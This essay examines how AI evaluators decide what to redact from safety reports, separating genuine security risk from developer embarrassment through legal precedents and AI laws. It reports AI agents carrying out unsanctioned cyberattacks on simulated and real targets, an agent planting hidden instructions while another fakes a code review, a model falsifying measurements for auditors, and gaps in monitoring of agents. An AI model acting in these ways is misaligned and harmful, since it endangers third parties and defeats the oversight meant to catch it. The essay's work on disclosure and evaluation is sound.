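UK AISI has published several results that the developers can't have welcomed. According to Help Net Security, 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs in the September tests ended in a complete supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed one in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 never did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, in this case through malicious code in open-source projects. Even after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

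No real systems were at risk. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that a tool called Petri used language models to simulate every part of the scenario. The institute switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity. It thought the main limitation was that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

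The December results came from a test called Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and chose not to plant a way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

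Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models' methods in general terms. The models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, formed hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This description shows readers that the models were doing something like research, but it gives far too little detail for anyone to copy the methods.

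The same result weakens the assumption that a summary is safe because it leaves readers to work out the techniques. The models received only an objective and worked out the techniques themselves. If an attacker has a model that can do this, a general description of a weakness may be nearly as useful as instructions. In October 2026, UK AISI reported a related experiment in which coding agents tried to rebuild AI tools for biology with only limited information about them. If agents can do this, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

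Both sets of figures leave out the safeguards. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged, as they are in the public versions. The figures suggest what an attacker could do after getting completely past the safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them. The institute also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Testing this way avoids publishing the most sensitive figure, the failure rate of a safeguard in use. But customers need to know how well the product is protected as sold, and they can't learn that from these results.

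UK AISI published one detail that a strict rule would have removed. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network of Zero Energy, a fictional company, and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. No attacker can use this detail, because the network belongs to no real company. The mistake also made the test easier than the institute had intended, so leaving it out would have been a material redaction.

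The institute has also disclosed a more serious failure of its own. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the actions. According to OpenAI, the institute had not given the agents explicit rules for using the open internet. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers had attacked real targets.

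The institute's technical report included a worked sample, which Willison discussed. In it, an agent proposes a change to a software project that contains hidden instructions for other AI systems, and a second agent pretends to have reviewed the code. An attacker could imitate this, but vouching for oneself under another name is an old trick. The sample showed readers what "unsanctioned action" meant in practice.

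Defenders had something to gain from the December figures, because the unfavourable result made the case for urgency much stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reported that, alongside the figures, the NCSC advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need internet access and to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that the advice wasn't new but said that the urgency was. He also cautioned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

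OpenAI responded publicly to the December results, saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-launch version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity help, according to TRT Haber. A developer that considers a finding misleading can usually add the missing context publicly, as OpenAI did, without removing anything.

### Between full release and silence

When a passage contains something dangerous, the evaluator can often delay publishing it, describe it less precisely or show it to fewer people, though readers lose something in each case.

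Evaluators who want to delay publication until a flaw is fixed can use a process that already exists in computer security. Since 1988 a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has received reports of flaws, helped the affected companies fix them, and arranged publication afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that embargoes of a few months used to be the norm. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

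Delaying publication works badly if the developer decides when the delay ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies contest the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repair and don't guarantee to act at all. A fixed deadline prevents indefinite postponement, but the finding may still be published too late to be useful. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a 90-day embargo on a finding about Sol would have ended after Astra's release. An evaluator can reduce this problem by announcing at once that it is withholding something and giving a publication date.

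An evaluator can publish a range instead of an exact figure. If the report says only that a filter fails less than 1% of the time, an attacker can't tell whether to expect a success after about 300 requests or 30,000. A customer can't tell either, and a hundredfold difference in reliability may decide whether the product is fit to use. Whoever picks the range can also abuse it. If a developer has promised extra protections for any model that scores above 50% on a test, and its model scores 52%, it would probably rather publish "40 to 60%" than "above 50%". Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the ranges before the test, with boundaries at the scores that trigger action.

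Removing the model's name hides which product is weakest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, for example, report universal jailbreaks in "two out of four frontier models" without naming the two. An attacker can find them by trying all four, but most customers can't do that, so they have no way to avoid the weaker models. The developers of the stronger models also get no credit. Because few companies build leading models, a release date or an unusual test condition may be enough to identify an unnamed one. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long they take to repair, which would require naming the models.

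A private annex lets the evaluator keep the exact figures and the name but show them to fewer people. This already happens informally. TRT Haber reported that Britain's Prime Minister received the December findings before UK AISI published them. An annex does the public little good unless its recipients can judge the material and are free to object if the public version is misleading. The evaluator also needs permission to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that most programmes for reporting jailbreaks impose confidentiality terms so broad that researchers can't tell governments or other developers what they found. Every additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

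An evaluator can also use a cryptographic commitment to prove later that it had the withheld details all along. It takes the withheld passage *m*, adds a long random string *r*, and puts the two through a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It then publishes only the fingerprint:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the passage from *c* or find a different passage with the same fingerprint. After the repair, the evaluator releases *r* and *m*, and any reader can recompute *c* and check that it matches. Without the random string, someone could guess likely passages, compute the fingerprint of each and look for a match.

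A commitment shows only that the passage existed when the evaluator published the fingerprint and that nobody has changed it since. The passage could still be false, or irrelevant to the public conclusion. If it must stay secret permanently, as the answer to a question about weaponising a pathogen might, the public can never check it against the fingerprint, although a government institute could do so in private.

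Commitments may be more useful in disputes about redaction. Before sending a draft to the developer for review, an evaluator could publish a fingerprint of each passage. If the developer later released a passage it had cut, by choice or under a court order, readers could use its fingerprint to confirm that the wording was original.

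## How can a rule separate danger from embarrassment?

Governments met this problem long before AI companies did, because an official who can keep secrets for security can use the same power to hide mistakes. Some American rules forbid secrecy for a bad purpose, such as avoiding embarrassment. Others don't depend on purpose and allow secrecy only if publication would cause harm in particular ways. A reviewer of AI evaluation reports could use both kinds of rule, but a rule about how harm arises is much easier to apply to a single passage.

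### Rules about purpose

US presidents set the rules for classifying national security information by executive order. The 1982 order barred officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, waste or mistakes, to spare anyone embarrassment, to limit competition, or to withhold information that did not need protection for national security. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, has nearly the same list in section 1.7.

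A similar list for nuclear weapons secrets, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions*, adds that officials may not classify information to delay the release of facts "bearing solely on" the environment or on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" excludes the hard cases, such as a report of a safety fault that a saboteur could also exploit.

Congress wrote the same ban into the law on "sensitive security information", unclassified material that could endanger transport if disclosed. Under 49 U.S.C. 114(r)(4) and a parallel statute published on GovInfo, nobody may use the label to prevent embarrassment. The parallel statute's grounds for withholding include detriment to transportation safety and the exposure of trade secrets, but nobody may use the statute to keep information from a congressional committee authorized to have it.

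The ban applies to private companies as well as agencies, according to the U.S. Senate's report on the bill. The report gives the example of Bayer, which had a fatal explosion at one of its chemical plants. The company's chief executive testified in 2009 that Bayer had invoked the label partly to avoid public debate about the highly toxic methyl isocyanate it stored above ground at the plant.

Congress knew Bayer's purpose because Bayer's officials admitted it, but a reviewer with a draft evaluation report will rarely have such an admission. The developer's security team and its communications team may both want the same paragraph removed, for different reasons, and the request may come from a lawyer who mentions only the security reason. The ban also doesn't settle what happens when a company has both purposes, as Bayer did.

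Even a reviewer who knew why someone wanted a passage cut would often get the wrong answer by deciding on that basis. Suppose an email shows that a developer wants to cut a working jailbreak because it is humiliating. The reviewer should still cut the passage, since attackers could use it. Now suppose an engineer sincerely but mistakenly believes that publishing a model's rate of cheating would help hackers. The reviewer should publish the rate despite the engineer's good intentions.

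A ban on redacting for bad purposes is still worth having. It gives employees a rule to point to when a manager asks them to call something a security matter. It also lets an investigator who can read internal messages punish a pattern of pretexts that no one could have proved from a single redaction. But the ban works mostly after the fact, so it does little to help a reviewer who has to decide beforehand whether a redaction is justified.

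### Rules about the route of the harm

The route of a harm is the chain of events from publication to damage. An attacker can use a published jailbreak to get past a filter and then hurt somebody. When readers learn something true but embarrassing about a developer, they think less of it and perhaps buy from someone else. A reviewer can usually tell which route is possible by reading the passage and asking what a person could do with it.

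American courts developed such a rule for commercial secrets. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from others. In 1979 the Public Citizen Health Research Group, a consumer organization, asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for records on lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The records included several thousand reports of adverse reactions.

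Under the case law of the time, commercial information was confidential if its release would cause substantial harm to the competitive position of the company that supplied it. Bad publicity about a lens could cause such harm. Judge Edwards (1983), in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration*, adopted a narrower reading from a law review article. Competitive harm had to flow from the "affirmative use of proprietary information by competitors". Losses from unhappy customers or employees didn't count, nor did losses from embarrassing publicity about, for example, a company's violations of safety law.

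Edwards also narrowed the meaning of "trade secret". The FDA had defined a trade secret as any information a business uses that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. Two legal scholars had pointed out that this definition would cover virtually all undisclosed health and safety test data. When the judges asked the government's lawyer for one example of commercial information it would not cover, the lawyer had none. Edwards required a trade secret to relate directly to the process of making the product, so reports of injured patients did not qualify.

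According to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, the same court later held, in 2001, that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets because they concerned the finished product rather than how the company made it. This distinction suits AI models quite well. By that reasoning, a model's tendency to cheat on tests would count as performance, unlike the recipe for training it, which concerns production.

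The lens manufacturers still kept most of their records secret. They had submitted a long expert report and many depositions on how rivals would benefit from their costly research, and Public Citizen had not properly rebutted them. Edwards sent back only seven documents for reconsideration. A rule that rejects embarrassment as a reason for secrecy therefore doesn't guarantee the release of safety data, because the same data may also be useful to a competitor. Congress had partly addressed this by requiring the FDA to publish detailed summaries of the safety and effectiveness information behind its major decisions on such devices, even when the summaries were based on trade secrets.

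### When the inspectors' findings are both

The closest precedent for an embedded evaluator's report may be a lawsuit involving the Defense Contract Management Agency. The agency keeps a regular presence at the factories of Sikorsky, which makes helicopters, and Pratt & Whitney, which makes aircraft engines. When it finds a problem, it sends the company a written correction request. In 2004 two Connecticut reporters asked for copies of some of these requests and related audit documents. The agency decided to release them with redactions, and the companies sued.

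The companies argued that rivals would show the findings to foreign customers, who would overreact because they didn't know how exacting American inspectors were. They also argued that rivals would learn from the documents how the companies built and inspected their products, and could use this to improve their own factories. In *United Technologies Corporation v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Henderson (2010) rejected the first argument outright, because showing a customer an unfavourable evaluation isn't an affirmative use of proprietary information. She accepted that the second argument could be right.

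The agency had already removed the text of the quality-control rules, the part it thought was sensitive. But the remaining pages identified particular parts and equipment, and described when the companies inspected them and by what criteria. Henderson sent the case back because the agency had simply asserted that release would cause no substantial harm, although the companies had pointed to specific technical information and explained by letter and affidavit how a rival could use it. She did not order the agency to withhold the pages.

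Her ruling requires an objector to identify the information and say what someone would do with it. "This will make us look bad" is not enough. The ruling also requires a reviewer who overrules a specific objection to say why the objection is wrong.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2019

The Supreme Court ended the competitive-harm test in a case that began when a newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked how much individual grocery shops received in food-stamp payments. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the decision, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the majority found no basis in the statute for requiring substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

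Once "confidential" no longer required any harm, it didn't matter whether the harm would come from a rival's use or from bad publicity. The Media Institute's *Requirement to Meet FOIA Foreseeable Harm Standard for Withholding Records* (2019) describes a brief whose signatories had objected that the grocery trade group's reading would let agencies withhold records over possible "negative publicity". Justice Breyer, writing for himself and two others, thought the old test too strict but would still have required genuine harm to economic or business interests, so disclosure would have to do more than "simply embarrass" the owner.

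A 2016 amendment to the Act, too recent to apply to the newspaper's request, restored a harm requirement. An agency can now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. A federal trial court in California held that the protected interest was confidentiality itself. In *Seife v. FDA*, Judge Chin (2022) reasoned that every disclosure would then meet the requirement, since disclosure always destroys confidentiality. He instead required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests.

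The journalist who brought that case lost anyway. He wanted unpublished details of studies of a muscular dystrophy drug, which a senior FDA official had approved against the reviewers' unanimous advice. The manufacturer explained how competitors could use the details to design their own studies, and Chin held that the Act has no exception for cases where publication would serve public health. Because the harm he found came from competitors, he didn't have to decide whether lost sales after bad publicity would also count as commercial harm, though on a literal reading of his test they might.

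Judges have also tried to exclude publicity at an earlier stage, by asking whether the information is commercial at all. Judge Pillard (2023) considered the government's refusal to identify the companies that supplied it with pentobarbital for executions. Her court held that the commercial consequences of disclosure don't, on their own, make information "commercial". FOIA Advisor's *Court opinion issued Mar. 31, 2024* (2024) reports that the trial court then protected the names anyway, because they revealed a sale to the government and so a basic commercial operation. The trial court also protected contract terms, after officials showed how a reader could combine them with public information to identify the suppliers. Because the officials specified that public information, their mosaic argument can be checked.

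A confidentiality rule like the one in *Argus Leader* would be a poor model for AI evaluation. The developer keeps private almost everything an embedded evaluator sees and shows it only under a promise of secrecy, so nearly the whole report would count as confidential. The older law was not much better for information that companies provided voluntarily, as AI developers mostly do. Since 1992 Henderson's court had treated such information as confidential if the provider would not customarily release it, and Pratt & Whitney's written responses to its inspectors stayed secret for that reason.

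The older test could also protect merely embarrassing information, because it let an agency withhold information if releasing it would impair the government's ability to get such information later. A developer could similarly say, truthfully, that it will stop inviting evaluators if they humiliate it. Courts traditionally gave this argument little weight when the law compelled a company to submit the information. The argument is stronger in AI testing because many evaluators depend on invitations. A reviewer who accepts it should say that the reason for withholding the passage is to keep access, instead of calling the passage dangerous.

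### A candidate rule

A rule that combines the best features of these would let a reviewer withhold an item on security grounds only if a named kind of actor could use it to cause a named harm more easily than with what is already public.

Naming the actor rules out vague references to "malicious parties". A criminal gang, a disgruntled employee and a lone amateur can do different things with the same information. The actor could even be an AI model, if a report explains how to evade a company's monitoring and later models train on the text. Naming the harm also prevents vagueness. Chin quotes a Senate report on the 2016 amendment that describes the standard as requiring "a specific identifiable harm". A developer with a real security worry should be able to meet that standard, at least in private.

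The word "use" is the main part of the rule that keeps embarrassment from counting as danger, but it needs a limit. A customer can use a bad safety score to choose another product, and a journalist can use it to write a hostile article. A determined lawyer could argue that each case has the actor, use and harm that the rule requires. The rule should therefore say that drawing a true conclusion about the developer and acting on it lawfully is not a harm. Threats against employees would still count as a harm, so a reviewer could remove staff names from a transcript.

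The comparison with public information is harder to apply. A reviewer can often judge how a passage could be used from the passage alone, but needs to know the field to judge what it adds. "More easily" also needs a threshold, because almost any fact saves somebody a few minutes. A sensible threshold would be whether the passage noticeably raises an attacker's chance of success or shortens the work enough to bring in people who would otherwise have given up.

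Under this rule, a reviewer could withhold the working attack on ChatGPT Agent until OpenAI fixed the flaws, but could not withhold Apollo's finding that GPT-5 would submit falsified measurements to auditors. OpenAI might lose a customer over that finding, but only because the customer had learned something true about GPT-5.

The rule deliberately gives little weight to the attention a finding might attract. A reviewer following it would publish a summary that reports only that testers got past a safeguard, because that doesn't help anyone repeat what they did. But a sentence that points readers to an overlooked method is useful to an attacker because it shortens the search, so the rule covers it.

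Trade secrets need their own rule, and Edwards's is a good start. Under it, a developer could withhold an item if a competitor could use it to build or improve a product, but not if the competitor could only quote it in an advertisement. The published report should label such a cut as commercial. Otherwise readers will assume that a deleted paragraph about training methods was dangerous, and later reviewers may treat the deletion as a precedent.

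### Four tests for a suspicious redaction

When a developer's security claim is plausible but hard to verify, a reviewer can look for signs that the real concern is embarrassment. None of the following tests is conclusive, and a developer that knows them can prepare for them.

A reviewer can ask whether the developer would still cut a detail if the result were reversed. If a developer wants to cut "the evaluator had four days, which was too few", the reviewer can ask whether it would also cut "the evaluator had thirty days, which was ample". Both sentences disclose the length of the evaluation, so if one is harmless, the other is too. This check works well for facts whose usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on whether they flatter anyone. It works badly for methods of attack, because a prompt that got past the filter is dangerous and one that failed usually isn't. A developer can therefore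 honestly want to publish the failed prompt and withhold the successful one. The developer can also get around the check by claiming it would have cut the detail either way.

A developer's past conduct is better evidence than what it says when asked. If it announced a low failure rate for last year's filter, it will find it hard to explain why this year's higher rate is a security secret. *Argus Leader* contains a version of this test, since the majority doubted that information could be confidential if its owner shares it freely. But circumstances change, and a success rate on hacking tasks might have been harmless when models could barely complete any. A new company also has no record to examine. The test rewards a developer that never publishes anything, too, which was close to Breyer's complaint about the majority's rule.

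The reviewer can also ask whether the developer would object to publishing an identical finding about a rival. If a jailbreak of the rival's model would be just as dangerous, a developer sincerely worried about danger should want both findings withheld. The question is also useful for an evaluator or government institute that handles reports on several companies, because it can compare its own decisions. The comparison proves less when one company can fix its model quickly and the other has released a model that anyone can download, since the same finding then stays dangerous for different lengths of time. It fails if all the developers agree to keep one another's bad results quiet.

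The last test is how much the reviewer asks to remove. If the danger lies in one prompt, the reviewer should remove only that prompt and leave the success rate, the date and the evaluator's conclusion. A request to delete the whole page suggests that something else on it is unwelcome. But the smallest safe cut can be hard to find. The defence agency thought it had removed enough when it took the quality-control rules out of the audits of Pratt & Whitney, but Henderson still saw revealing details in what was left. A cautious security engineer who remembers such a case may ask in good faith to delete a full page.

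These tests are most informative together. Suppose a developer wants to remove an entire section on failed safeguards, but published the equivalent section a year ago when the results were good, and can't say what an attacker would do with the overall failure rate. This doesn't prove a bad motive, but the reviewer doesn't need to prove one. The developer hasn't shown how publishing the section could lead to harm, and the tests give the reviewer good reason not to give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

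### Passages that are dangerous and embarrassing

Many of the findings that developers most want to suppress are both dangerous and embarrassing. Under a rule about routes to an attack, an embarrassing passage should be cut if, and only if, it would help an attacker. The practical problem is usually separating the dangerous details from the embarrassing ones within a few lines of text.

In an invented example, an evaluator's draft reports that testers got past a developer's biological weapons filter in two hours using a particular kind of file, and that the developer had known of the weakness for five months but launched the model anyway. Naming the kind of file would help someone copy the attack, so the reviewer should leave that detail out until the developer repairs the filter. The two-hour figure may encourage an attacker slightly, but it doesn't show how to get past the filter.

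The reviewer should publish the five-month delay and the decision to launch. Without them, a reader would mistake the finding for an ordinary software flaw, when it is evidence about how the company treats known risks. The delay is the most embarrassing part, but a developer might argue, with some reason, that disclosing it is also dangerous because it suggests that the weakness is still open. However, an attacker would still have to find the weakness, and the developer can remove the danger by repairing it.

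Sometimes the same fact embarrasses a developer and helps an attacker. Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that a developer's monitoring misses every AI agent that runs under one type of internal account, and that these agents do 40% of the work. An employee planning to steal the model could use that account type to avoid monitoring. If the report left out the account type, the public would still learn how serious the gap is, because monitoring misses 40% of agent activity. But if only one type of account does that much work, an employee could identify it from the percentage. The reviewer might then publish "a substantial share" and set a date for releasing the exact figure, but give the figure to the board and a government institute immediately.

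The candidate rule permits this redaction, but the redaction is still material, because "a substantial share" could mean 15% or 60%. The public version should therefore state the evaluator's conclusion about the gap in full and make clear that the reviewer chose the vague wording, so that readers don't mistake it for the evaluator's uncertainty.

Bayer's storage tanks present a different problem. A saboteur might like to know how much of a toxic chemical sits above ground, and so would the people who live next door. The candidate rule covers only whether the saboteur gains something beyond what is public. It doesn't weigh that gain against the neighbours' interest, just as the Act in Chin's case had no exception for public health. This doesn't matter for a weapon recipe, because no public benefit would justify printing it. But a strict reading would give the wrong result for a fact that helps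 an attacker a little and warns thousands of people. The threshold on "more easily" can exempt some of these facts, but a reviewer may sometimes have to admit that a passage carries a small risk and publish it anyway.

### What AI laws allow developers to redact

The new laws on advanced AI mostly regulate how harm comes about rather than purpose. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a report when they release a model, and the larger developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, has a similar aim. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

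| | Grounds for redaction | Must the developer give the public a reason? | What happens to the full text? | Express ban on hiding embarrassment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other law | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | The developer keeps it for five years | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy of employees or customers, legal confidentiality | No | State officials can ask for a version with only the cuts that federal law requires | No |
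| EU code of practice | Protecting safety and security measures, sensitive commercial information | No | The EU's AI Office receives the fuller reports | No |

New York's entry may not match the text that takes effect in January 2027, because the governor signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's.

None of the three includes reputation among its grounds, so a developer that redacted a result purely to avoid embarrassment would be breaking the rule, though it would be unlikely to give that as its reason. Developers could make the same vague claims about "public safety" as before, but California at least requires them to describe what is missing and why. The commercial grounds leave more room for abuse. If a court read "trade secret" as broadly as the FDA once did, almost any unpublished test result could qualify, because rivals don't know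 it and would like to. Edwards's narrower definition wouldn't automatically apply, because he confined it to the Freedom of Information Act. The European ground, "sensitive commercial information", is even looser, and in the everyday sense of the words it includes a safety failure that would drive away customers.

An AI law could close most of this gap by adding one sentence that expressly bans withholding information to prevent embarrassment. The transport-security law already combines such a ban with grounds based on effect. An AI law could also borrow Edwards's limit and allow a commercial redaction only if a competitor could use the information in its own products.

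California's SB 53 offers a partial substitute, because it also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a developer published a reassuring score and redacted the paragraph that undermined it, a prosecutor might be able to argue that the remaining text was misleading, however the developer had labeled the redaction. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so the developer's state of mind would again be in dispute.

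These clauses cover only documents that developers publish themselves. Private contracts govern whether an outside evaluator can publish its own report and how a reviewer can edit it. The agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research, for example, has its own term on redactions.

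## What have AI developers withheld from outside evaluators' reports, and on what grounds?

Evaluators have described what a developer cut from a report in only a few cases. The stated reason was usually commercial, occasionally safety, and never embarrassment. Most of these descriptions come from METR, which has judged Anthropic's redactions and has also had to submit its own drafts to Anthropic and OpenAI. These cases probably show developers at their best, because a developer with something to hide is less likely to invite an outsider to comment on its redactions.

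### An outside opinion on Anthropic's redactions

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk" from its model Claude Opus 4.6. This is the risk that the model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages that the public version leaves out. The criteria in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerns a draft of 3 March 2026, are:

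- Scope: what kind of material is missing, and how much of it.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the developer gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether anything missing bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Embarrassment is not among these grounds, but a reviewer who checks the justification would notice if a passage labelled as a trade secret contained only damaging results.

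The materiality criterion covers missing passages that bear on a disagreement between METR and Anthropic, but not a secret fact that may be why they agree. Readers who can't see that fact have less reason to share the agreement, so cutting it also changes what they can conclude about the risk.

Each of Anthropic's five redactions had a footnote giving the reason. Four cited "intellectual property protection". METR accepted that label in general, but noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth footnote cited "public safety reasons". METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons", because the passage also concerned how Anthropic protects its own operations.

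These corrections are small, but the labels matter because "commercially sensitive" is looser than "intellectual property." Intellectual property is something a company has made and a rival could copy, such as a training method. "Commercially sensitive," which resembles the ground in the European code, could also cover a merely embarrassing result. METR gave no sign that Anthropic had used the label that way.

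METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. Anthropic therefore cut somewhat more than it needed to, even though it invited outside comment and labelled its redactions almost correctly.

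### Information that never reached the report

A count of redactions misses information that the developer never put in the report. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about Opus 4.6, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public version.

One answer concerned the model's willingness to help with AI safety research. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused such work less often than earlier models, and METR objected that this was weak evidence without an analysis of the cause. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause in private. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but not what it was. Anthropic's report has no footnote marking the omission because the explanation was never part of the report.

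METR was able to publish some of Anthropic's less flattering answers. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also admitted to methodological problems in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could finish a suspicious side task unnoticed. These problems had probably made the model look more capable of this than it was. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

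Evaluators can also drop criticism because the developer has addressed it. After reading METR's initial review, Anthropic revised its report, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. The updated review lists all eight removed issues, so readers can see METR's original objections.

The practice had improved since the previous year. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR judged the redactions by the same criteria. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR gave these totals but did not list what it had dropped.

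In the pilot, Anthropic redacted technical details about its training data filtering, its training methods, the differences between model generations, and the progress of its internal research. It gave two general reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, whereas the 2026 report included a reason for each redaction. METR agreed that every redaction fell under one of the two general reasons. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which assured readers that nothing else had been removed.

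### What developers did to METR's own reports

Anthropic also checked METR's reviews before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic changed nothing in the 2025 review. In 2026, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic's training had changed between two models, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

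Anthropic also had a general right to veto the 2026 review. METR explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted to limit future checks to redactions. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared, but they wouldn't have known what it contained.

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI automating research and development, and was able to publish harsh criticism of it. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from this automation was very low, but METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It published this review alongside a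 later one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and advised readers to refer to the original.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in this review, as it did in both sabotage reviews, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. The published record therefore shows that Anthropic tolerates being told that its reasoning is weak. It doesn't yet show how Anthropic would respond if a reviewer concluded that one of its models was dangerous.

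What OpenAI withholds depends partly on who publishes. The company told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its system cards contain excerpts from evaluators' reports that both sides have agreed on, and that OpenAI has the final say over the cards' content. An evaluator who publishes separately can say more, but OpenAI also reviewed METR's separate report on GPT-5, and the checklist details and other material that Sato listed were cut. He didn't give a ground for each cut, so readers can't tell whether any of them concerned security.

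The checklist is probably the greatest loss, because METR uses such checklists to confirm the assumptions behind its conclusions. METR has published the questions from a similar checklist that it gave Anthropic in 2025. It asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, that it had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning, and that the testers could get roughly the best performance the company had seen itself. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but a critic can see from the questions what would have to be true for METR's conclusions to hold.

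OpenAI had a legal right to block some of the conclusions in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR says it was free to publish any part that depended only on information that had since become public. METR's conclusions about how well OpenAI detects misbehaviour, which were mostly reassuring, relied partly on internal incidents that OpenAI had described to it in private. If those incidents had suggested that OpenAI was losing track of its models, OpenAI could have stopped METR from saying so.

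### Edits that leave no mark

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the break-in. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, according to Reuters. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

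METR had been able to say that OpenAI's review did not alter the tone of the GPT-5.6 Sol report. A change of tone or emphasis is harder to detect than a redaction, because it leaves no gap in the text, and it can matter as much. For example, a failure reads very differently in the opening paragraph than on page 30.

METR and Redwood also said that when drafting, editing and redacting, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This is a reasonable concern, since their investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. They had planned two days on site and ended up with six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. But if an evaluator softens a sentence to preserve future access, the developer benefits without having to ask, and a check on redactions would miss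 the change.

The most restrictive publication terms on record applied to a separate project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the internal system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had made redactions.

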